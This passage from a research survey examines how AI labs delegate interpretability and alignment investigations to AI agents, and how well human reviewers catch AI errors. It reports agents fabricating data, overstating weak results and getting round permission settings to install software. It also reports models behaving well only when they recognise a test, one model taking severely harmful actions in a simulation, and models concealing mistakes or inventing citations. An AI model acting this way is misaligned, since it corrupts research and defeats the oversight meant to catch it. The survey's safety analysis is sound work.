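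The last premise is that no answer key exists to score the interpreter. This seems right for real incidents. More evidence led Anthropic to replace its first explanation with a better-supported one, but nobody can look up whether "biased reasoning and recklessness" is correct. Even where a score exists, it may measure something slightly different. Chen and colleagues, whose agents raised scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour, describe their benchmarks as only proxies for how models behave in deployment.

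When nobody can score the work, Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss some errors by people and AI agents alike, and the agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And they can produce so much research that nobody can keep track of which findings depend on one another. METR's investigators would probably recognise this problem.

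Counting findings that depend on each other as separate evidence can make a weak conclusion look strong. Anthropic considers it notable that the autoencoder's explanations and the model's answers to questions point in the same direction. Suppose the model was initially as likely to be insincere as sincere, and each finding is twice as likely if it was insincere. If the findings are independent, the probability of insincerity rises to 80%. If the autoencoder is only describing the answers, as the innocent reading suggests, its explanations add no evidence and the probability is 67%.

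In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on later correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. An AI interpreter with something to hide could also deliberately misstate a motive in a single sentence, and the rest of the evidence might fit the false version equally well.

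### Two replies

Human judges reading the transcripts must also choose among the several goals that fit a behaviour. Anthropic published its July claim after taking the model's stated belief largely at face value, and the monitor later made much the same mistake with the same kind of text. This is a strong reply to the first premise, because the difficulty is no reason to prefer a person to a machine. It also suggests that the source of the evidence matters more than who reads it, since a judge who sees only what the model did cannot be persuaded by its explanations.

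The reply is weaker against the worry that AI analysts share errors with the model they are judging. People share biases too, but they were not trained on the same data as the model, and in some cases METR's AI analysts were instances of that model. Using an interpreter from another developer would reduce this overlap but not remove it, since developers train on much of the same text.

The second reply is that anyone can test the predictions that follow from a claim about goals. DeepMind's study is the best example. Its main conclusion depends on five counts of compliance that a reader can understand directly, and it would stand even if Gemini had misclassified all of its own reasoning.

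Such tests can only distinguish between goals that somebody thought to list, which is how the puzzle explanation survived. They are also hard to run for the most worrying goals, because researchers would have to stage the situation and the model may realise this, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do to a real target.

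A test also requires access to the model. As The Decoder reports, METR wants full investigations to examine whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and it expects this to take weeks or months. Neither question fell within the scope of its six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the incident were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, encrypted and closed to research. METR's researchers could read what those agents had written, but they could not change one fact in a transcript and see what the model would have done.

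## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divided the work, 2024 to 2026

Labelling was the first job that AI companies handed over to AI models in bulk. OpenAI gave it to GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic used automatic labels in its 2024 study of the features of one of its own models. By 2026, AI models were also reading most of the transcripts in large investigations and running some of the experiments. The table shows who did each of the six jobs in seven pieces of work.

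| Work | Question | Labelling | Experiments | Hypotheses | Counterexamples | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | People | – | People | People | – | People |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini and shutdown (2025) | People | Gemini, with people checking a sample | People | People | People | People |
| Goodfire, research agent (2025) | People | Agent | Agent | People and agent | Critic agent | Agent drafts, people check |
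| Anthropic, test audit with planted saboteurs (January 2026) | People | Agent | Agent | People | One person, using the agent's scores | One person |
| Anthropic, audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | People | Natural language autoencoder | People, with Claude rewriting prompts | Autoencoder and people | People | People |
| METR, OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face (2026) | People | Agents | None possible | People and agents | A second agent, at least once | People |
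| Anthropic, security incidents (2026) | People | Language models | People, with models grading the reruns | People | People | People |

Labelling here includes sorting and summarising transcripts, the equivalent job when researchers study behaviour instead of neurons. A dash means that the job played no clear part. "People" means that the published account credits the researchers, who may still have used a model to write code or discuss ideas. Readers can't infer practices that a laboratory hasn't reported, and author lists don't show how people and models divided the work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which investigated mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, marks the lead and core contributors among its 27 authors, but this doesn't show which feature descriptions a person wrote and which a model drafted.

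People chose the question in every row, and AI did the labelling wherever there was any. Either people or AI did the jobs in between. When Google DeepMind and Anthropic edited prompts or transcripts to see whether a model's behaviour changed, people designed the edits. Agents designed the experiments in Goodfire's work and in the January audit, where the aim was to cover a lot quickly.

People also drew the final conclusions, but this is less reassuring because models had already sorted the evidence. Agents lost evidence in both Anthropic's first search for security incidents and the January audit. The seven cases also aren't a random sample, because companies choose which investigations to publish.

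### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the team changed course because its progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour it now cares about, which involves large models, long written reasoning and tool use. The team now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable stand-in for it, called a proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

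The shutdown study followed this recipe. Methods that look inside a model took a lot of resources to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers tried reading and prompting first, and stopped there because that worked. People could handle a problem of that size themselves, which helps explain why the study's row in the table has so many entries for them.

The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuilt activations, and in hindsight Nanda and colleagues think they learned little from that measure. They learned more by trying to use the features in practice. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They still find SAEs good at finding things nobody was looking for, but researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset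 for it. On this evidence, a machine's list of features is most useful before anyone has a hypothesis.

A proxy task can also make delegation safer. One proxy task in the post is to find a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model acting deceptively. An agent could search for this change unsupervised, and a person could check the result by running the two prompts. But someone has to choose a good proxy. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. An agent that works hard to raise its score, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's did, would probably end up with a detector like this sooner than a person would.

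For research driven by curiosity, the team sets a time limit and aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. They advise against extending the limit more than once. The rule is meant for people who get absorbed in fruitless ideas, as Anthropic's auditing agent also did. A deadline and an outside reader would be easy to impose on an agent too.

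### What Google DeepMind gives to agents

Nanda and colleagues say one of the field's real gains is that researchers have systematised some investigations enough for agents to carry them out. In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes using language models to search the transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for anything odd. The models found unusual displays of emotion and signs that Gemini 3 Pro knew it was being tested. The search should work because any habit this training reinforced probably appeared in some transcript first. Researchers do not have to specify the oddity in advance, and a person can read each flagged transcript.

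The post also proposes a more ambitious use of AI, an investigator agent that would find out what caused a model's action after a cheap automatic monitor flagged it. The agent would change details of the situation and use interpretability tools. It would be expensive and so run rarely, but it would cost less than a human investigation. This would hand over more of the work than the shutdown study did, because the agent would form and test the hypotheses. In December 2025 this was still an idea, and the team expected AI to take over much labour-intensive research but was not sure which parts.

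Some of the team's methods are already suited to automation. To measure how much one sentence in a model's reasoning matters, researchers can restart the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it gets the right answer. If it succeeds 40 times in the first set and 85 in the second, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 45 percentage points, with a sampling error of around 6. A chain of 200 sentences needs about 20,000 restarts, because the point after one sentence is also the point before the next. A program can run all the restarts and rank the sentences. The ranking doesn't explain why a sentence matters, but it gives a person or an agent a place to start.

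The choice of question caused more argument than the use of agents. One commenter on the post objected to choosing research by its expected effect on safety, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how a major breakthrough will matter, and that Newton or Darwin would have struggled to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they report disagreement within the team about how much of it to do. They think too many researchers already prefer it because it is more appealing. No experiment could settle this quickly, and an agent's choice of question would be at least as hard to assess, which is a good reason for people to keep choosing the questions.

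### A perfect score that people doubted

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when its existing alignment tests, run before the model's release, showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to a suspiciously low 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model with a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, they might be (5, 2) on the prompt that looks like a test and (1, 2) on the other. The direction would then be (4, 0), and subtracting it from a later activation of (6, 3) would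 leave (2, 3). The model then continues as if the situation looked less like a test. With its awareness of testing reduced this way, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly solved the problem and some misbehaviour may have stayed hidden. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Nanda and colleagues consider ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Still, the result shows that the 0% figure was unreliable.

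No SAE feature did better than this simple direction, despite years of work on SAEs. The more important contribution came earlier, when people saw a perfect score and suspected the test was flawed, whereas an automated audit that reported only the score would have passed the model.

Nanda and colleagues also describe the general approach of Lindsey's team. The researchers start from an interesting question or an odd behaviour and try every method they have, including features, steering, prefilling and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. This approach would be harder to delegate than Google DeepMind's, because an agent exploring without a score needs another way to tell whether it is getting closer to an answer, and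 Goodfire found that its agents lacked one.

### Goodfire's experimenter agent

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* draws lessons from several months of interpretability experiments with an agent called Scribe. It distinguishes agents that build software from agents that run experiments. A software agent can keep working until its tests pass, but an experimenter agent has no similar way to tell whether its result is correct, or when to give up and accept that there is no effect.

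In an early trial, researchers gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, an SAE trained on it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It picked out a feature that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Goodfire's researchers and the Arc Institute had already published the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. This is evidence that Scribe can find real features, though it is weaker if the language model behind Scribe was trained on the paper. Scribe also looked for the neurons GPT-2 uses to produce the digits of pi, and steered an image generator using the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces.

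The most helpful setup was a live notebook, in which the agent runs code piece by piece while the target model stays loaded. When a line fails, the agent can fix it without starting again. The notebook also keeps the code, results and comments in one file, which matters because human checking is the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire can use. But it created a security risk, because some agents found they could use it to install software after the permission settings blocked the usual way.

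Goodfire found that its agents erred towards optimism, in several ways:

- Cutting corners: an agent that could not download a dataset made up data showing the trend it expected.
- Spinning weak results: an agent reported the one input in 100 that worked, or described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal".
- Mistaking bugs for breakthroughs: an agent accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in its own code.

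An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are flagged). If half the items are correct, flagging items by coin flip gives about 0.5 on both, and so an F1 score of about 0.5. Depending on the data, the agent's "signal" may have been no better than that. The third error is the opposite of what happened with Sonnet 4.5, where a perfect score made the researchers suspicious.

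Goodfire thinks better models will eliminate many of these errors. In the meantime, it has used a second agent as a critic, which either reviews finished experiments or watches them run and steps in when it sees a shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4. Using two different models also makes it less likely that both will make the same mistake. Goodfire does not report how many errors its critics miss.

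### Ideas from agents and unread results

Scribe's successes weaken the case for having only people supply hypotheses. Goodfire found that models suggest surprisingly good follow-up experiments once they have seen an initial result. Models also know something about almost every field. If Evo 2 behaves differently at the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, a machine learning specialist might see nothing remarkable, but an agent recognises these as the three stop codons, which mark where a gene's protein-coding part ends.

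People on a project get much of their knowledge from chat threads, abandoned ideas and weeks of conversation with colleagues, and an agent starting a new session has none of it. Goodfire regards the lack of long-term memory as a crucial limitation. People are therefore better placed to judge whether a question is worth asking now, though an agent may see a connection that nobody on the team has the background to notice.

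Goodfire also argues that unchecked experiments do less harm than unchecked software. Code that nobody understands obstructs everyone who has to build on it, whereas an unread experiment does not stop researchers from working on related questions. This holds only until another agent uses the result as a premise, which adds to the tangle of dependent findings that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. Labelling each result as checked or unchecked would help, provided agents had to include the label whenever they used the result.

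Goodfire recommends running several agents on the same open question because they tend to try different approaches, and one useful insight justifies running them all. If the agents reach the same answer, Goodfire counts that as replication, though weaker replication if they share a base model.

The company expects researchers to work more like principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, spending more time planning, writing down their reasons, supervising agents and reviewing their work. The company said in its post that this shift had gone further with software agents than with experimenter agents.

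### What it means that Claude "leads" 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar change across its whole research and development, where Claude "led" 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, at which a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task from start to finish. Scripps News adds that the human mainly reviews and approves the work instead of guiding each step. More than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a collaborator, and no measured area has reached AL5.

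Of the six jobs, a person at AL4 states the task and approves the result, and Claude does most of the rest. Goodfire uses Scribe in a similar way. People did much more of the work in the shutdown study and in Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents, where they proposed the explanations and designed the tests.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A lenient rater would inflate the 26%. Constant leniency could not easily explain the rise from under 1%, because it would have raised the February figure too. A change in the rating model or its instructions between the two months could explain it, so the comparison depends on the rater being consistent. The scale also measures how much of a task Claude carries out, not how often the result is right.

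Nobody can work out from the overall 26% how much of the interpretability work Claude led. If interpretability made up 2% of the measured work, for example, Claude could have reached 26% overall by leading none of it and 26.5% of everything else, or all of it and 24.5% of everything else, and both are plausible.

Anthropic reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development went to safety work. Of the computing power used in the AI-driven part of that research, about 12% went to safety. The higher share suggests that safety researchers are not holding back from using agents. But safety work includes much more than interpretability, and Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

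Human reviewers see only a small part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined each action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions. A second system reviewed the activity afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Both systems look for actions that an agent should not take, so they would presumably miss a wrong conclusion drawn from a permitted experiment.

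There is stronger evidence that AI can run research code than that it can decide what the results mean. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Because the benchmark supplies the question, the method and the correct answer, it tests only the experimental job.

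In the same week as Anthropic's index, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, Scripps News reports. In some of these, models concealed mistakes or fabricated a citation. The disclosure doesn't show how much research OpenAI delegates or how often such incidents occur. But concealed mistakes and invented sources are the faults that would matter most in an agent writing up an interpretability study, and a reviewer who saw only the finished write-up could easily miss them.

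### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a change at Anthropic much like the one Google DeepMind had announced a year earlier. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

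One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less informative reasoning would weaken the least laborious kind of investigation, in which people read what the model wrote and test the ideas they get from it, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. It would be an equal problem for AI analysts such as METR's, which worked from the same kind of text.

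If written reasoning becomes less useful, investigators will rely more on tools that read activations. With some of these tools, such as natural language autoencoders, a model writes the evidence, so models would produce more of the evidence even if people kept all their current tasks.

Lindsey also writes of a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. Google DeepMind wants rigorous evidence for a similar reason, because a company that found a model scheming would have to persuade others to take serious action. Its team aims to gather enough evidence to settle a specific claim about a single incident, rather than to prove that a model is aligned in general. An agent can search far more material about the incident than a person could, and the people who publish the claim can show others the transcripts and experiments it depends on.

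## How well people catch errors in AI-written explanations

Laboratories that give work to agents usually keep people as reviewers, which protects the results only if the reviewers notice mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts something the machine got wrong, such as the label "boats" for a neuron that responds to verbs. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine left it out, such as by approving the label "so far" for a feature that also responds to "thus far".

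Aviation researchers first described this bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The clearest measurements now come from medicine.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what doctors do next. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

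| Readers | Number | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave mammograms the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

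The AI's suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%. Weighting the table's two accuracy columns in the same proportions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced, so the first two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the study measures how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. A real product would presumably be wrong less than 30% of the time. But a 30% error rate is plausible in interpretability, where 38% of Delphi's labels failed Parkhamchuk and Payne's check.

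Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. A biopsy or a later scan often shows radiologists who was right, but interpretability researchers get no such feedback on what a neuron means.

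Errors of omission can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the share of cancers the median reader detected fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the drop seems to have happened partly because they stopped searching where the AI had found nothing.

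### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

In an experiment closer to interpretability, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each participant also got one of two popular tools that show how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction.

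The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same category of federal employee.

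On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems. They did best on the two general questions, one of which was whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. They made 11 of a possible 44 catches on the four faults planted in the data, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a catch. Their average confidence that they understood the tool's charts was 5.6 out of 7.

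Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw explanations with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other half did and were no more likely to express suspicion. Across both groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready to deploy.

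These tools produced charts, but agents write fluent English, which may be more persuasive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its answer convincing when the answer was wrong.

### One neuron with three meanings

A reviewer can read the evidence carefully and still approve a wrong label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google showed how in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model from 2018. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron, which is the usual way of working out what a neuron detects. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking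 objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song meanings", and a reviewer who checked that label against the same questions would have agreed, because the questions do share a theme. Their mistake would have been to attribute the theme to the neuron alone, when it also depends on the dataset.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the top ones for something or a random sample. A set counted only if both annotators saw a pattern in it:

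| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Annotators saw patterns in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of real neurons, even though a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons and there is no reason to expect it to stand for one concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to BERT placing similar sentences near one another, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be alike. They also attribute it partly to the annotators, one of whom reported 23 patterns in 40 sets while another reported 40 in 25, though the two did not see the same sets.

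The illusion affects one of the field's standard checks. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that when researchers use human judges, they most often have them rate whether a description fits the examples that activate a feature most strongly. It also reports that human evaluation of any kind is less common in this field than in related ones.

### How reliably people rate descriptions

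Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, designed a better way to check explanations of neurons in image models. They show online workers a concept and 15 images and ask which images contain the concept, rather than whether a description fits the images that activate the neuron most. They then calculate how well the answers correlate with the neuron's activations over images of all kinds.

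The workers made mistakes on about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, this error rate can make most of the marked images wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard. A worker would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 of the others, so only about 6% of the marked images would contain a lizard. If two workers with independent errors both mark an image, the chance that it contains a lizard rises to 31%, and with three it is 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues use this reasoning to combine ratings, and they also choose more informative images to show. Together these changes cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

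More sophisticated explainers did not score better in the ratings. Descriptions from MAIA, an agent that experiments on vision models, had an average correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' activations, compared with 0.19 for a simpler method that fits the neuron's whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that methods like MAIA focus too much on the strongest activations. They also warn that workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions.

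Other studies report much better results from people, but on easier tasks. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used feature descriptions to predict which passages would activate the features, and their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts had few bad descriptions to catch. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the work of GPT-5-mini, the automatic judge, and their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time. This is reassuring about the judge, but it also suggests that people who repeat an automatic test on the same passages will rarely find errors it missed.

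In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated an agent's interpretations of 40 SAE features. They largely agreed on how plausible the interpretations were. On whether an interpretation was good enough, one annotator matched the system's own score in 38 cases and the other in 37. They agreed on only 70% of features, however, when they had to say how a feature's input related to its effect on the output. Agreement about plausibility is also weak evidence of accuracy. The BERT annotators disagreed about only 8% of the neurons, but many of the patterns they found did not carry over to other text.

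No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors interpretability researchers catch in a set of agent-written explanations, some of them known to be wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which machine learning researchers have an hour to find 36 errors planted in an agent-written paper. The experiment compares reviewers who have an AI auditor with reviewers who have only the paper and the code.

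### What review leaves behind

Peer review provides another estimate of how many errors people catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 explanations, 300 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 60% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. They reject 180 and accept 820, of which 120 are wrong. Review has cut the error rate from 30% to about 15%.

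More generally, let *w* be the share of explanations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject by mistake. The share of accepted explanations that are wrong is then

*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

The next table applies the measured rates to the same 1,000 explanations, assuming that peer reviewers never reject a correct explanation. As a simplification, it counts a radiologist's correct rating as a correct verdict on the AI's suggestion.

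| Reviewers who perform like | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 60% | 0% | 820 | 120 (15%) |
| The 203 peer reviewers | 33% | 0% | 900 | 200 (22%) |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 736 | 162 (22%) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 800 | 240 (30%) |

In the last row, the reviewers reject right and wrong explanations at the same rate, so the accepted ones are as unreliable as the original batch, and 140 good explanations are lost. The invented 60% is higher than any of the measured rates, but reviewers who know that 30% of the batch is wrong would probably be more careful than ordinary peer reviewers.

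### When agents produce more than people can read

All these rates apply only if someone reads every explanation. Software companies have already faced more AI output than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. By April 2026 output per developer had roughly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of the changes.

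The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

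Code quality did not visibly decline. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. Interpretability has no similar measures, because a wrong label for a feature inside a model doesn't crash anything and can stay in a database until someone relies on it.

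If the reviewers in the invented example read only 39% of the explanations properly and approve the rest unread, about 25% of the accepted explanations are wrong instead of 15%. If they read only 21%, about 27% are wrong. Reviewers with so little time would do better to read a random 100 explanations closely. If 30 of those are wrong, they know that about 30% of the whole batch is wrong, give or take 5 percentage points, and can send it back.

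The software company filled the gap with automated reviewers, which checked 84% of changes by the end of the study. Tests on scientific papers give some idea of what such reviewers can do. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure how often the systems flagged sound claims as errors.

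AI reviewers find things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI to be correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people, so a second AI reviewer adds less new criticism than a second person.

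AI reviewers are also poor at judging which problems matter. In the case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they found the flaws that human experts considered most damning but listed them among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. In a study cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents reviewed 72 student projects and reliably caught faults in code and data but missed problems of interpretation. Most of the 203 peer reviewers also missed the unsupported conclusions, so a human and an AI reviewer together may still miss such errors.

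### Three ways to help reviewers

Reviewers might catch more errors if they wrote down their own view before seeing the AI's, looked at the raw data before the explanation, or chose between rival explanations. The experiments on radiologists, data scientists and BERT annotators did not compare reviewers who did these things with reviewers who didn't, so the evidence for all three is indirect.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* comes closest to testing what happens when people commit to a view before seeing the AI's. Trainee radiologists rated a mammogram and then reassessed it with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI. Committing first therefore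 doesn't stop people from deferring to a machine, but it leaves a record of when they did. It should help most with omissions, since a reviewer who has already written down "thus far" will notice if the label leaves it out. Because it takes time, it is more practical for one hypothesis about a mechanism than for thousands of labels.

Seeing raw data is not enough to catch errors. The BERT annotators saw only raw sentences, without an explanation, and still found patterns in random directions. The data has to include cases that could contradict the label, such as weaker activations or text from another source. For example, neuron 221 looked simple until the researchers tried a second dataset.

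That second dataset also supplied a rival explanation, which made the researchers doubt the original one. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study could not make such a comparison because each saw either the real explanations or the scrambled ones. Seeing both side by side would probably have made them more suspicious. But if an AI writes the rival explanations, they may all leave out the same thing.

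The experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, but experience takes years to acquire. Short training for peer reviewers brought only modest improvements. Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test these measures.

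A laboratory could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong explanations into their queue. If they catch 60 of 100, their catch rate is about 60%, with a sampling error of 5 points. The laboratory could then test whether rival explanations help by giving them to half the reviewers. With 100 planted errors in each half, a catch rate of 80% against 60% would be a clear improvement, but 65% against 60% could easily be chance.

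## Robot scientists and machine-checked proofs

In 2009, fourteen years before OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons, King, Rowland and colleagues described a laboratory robot called Adam in *The Automation of Science*. Adam proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran the experiments, and analysed the results. Technicians only had to supply materials and remove waste.

Adam looked for the yeast genes that make certain enzymes, proteins that each speed up a particular chemical reaction. Biologists knew that yeast carried out these reactions but not which genes were responsible. Adam had a model of yeast's chemistry, written by people, and a database of genes from many species. When a yeast gene resembled one that makes the right enzyme in another species, Adam proposed that the yeast gene makes it too. To test this, it took a yeast strain without the gene, added a substance connected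 with the reaction, and checked whether the substance affected the strain's growth differently from that of normal yeast.

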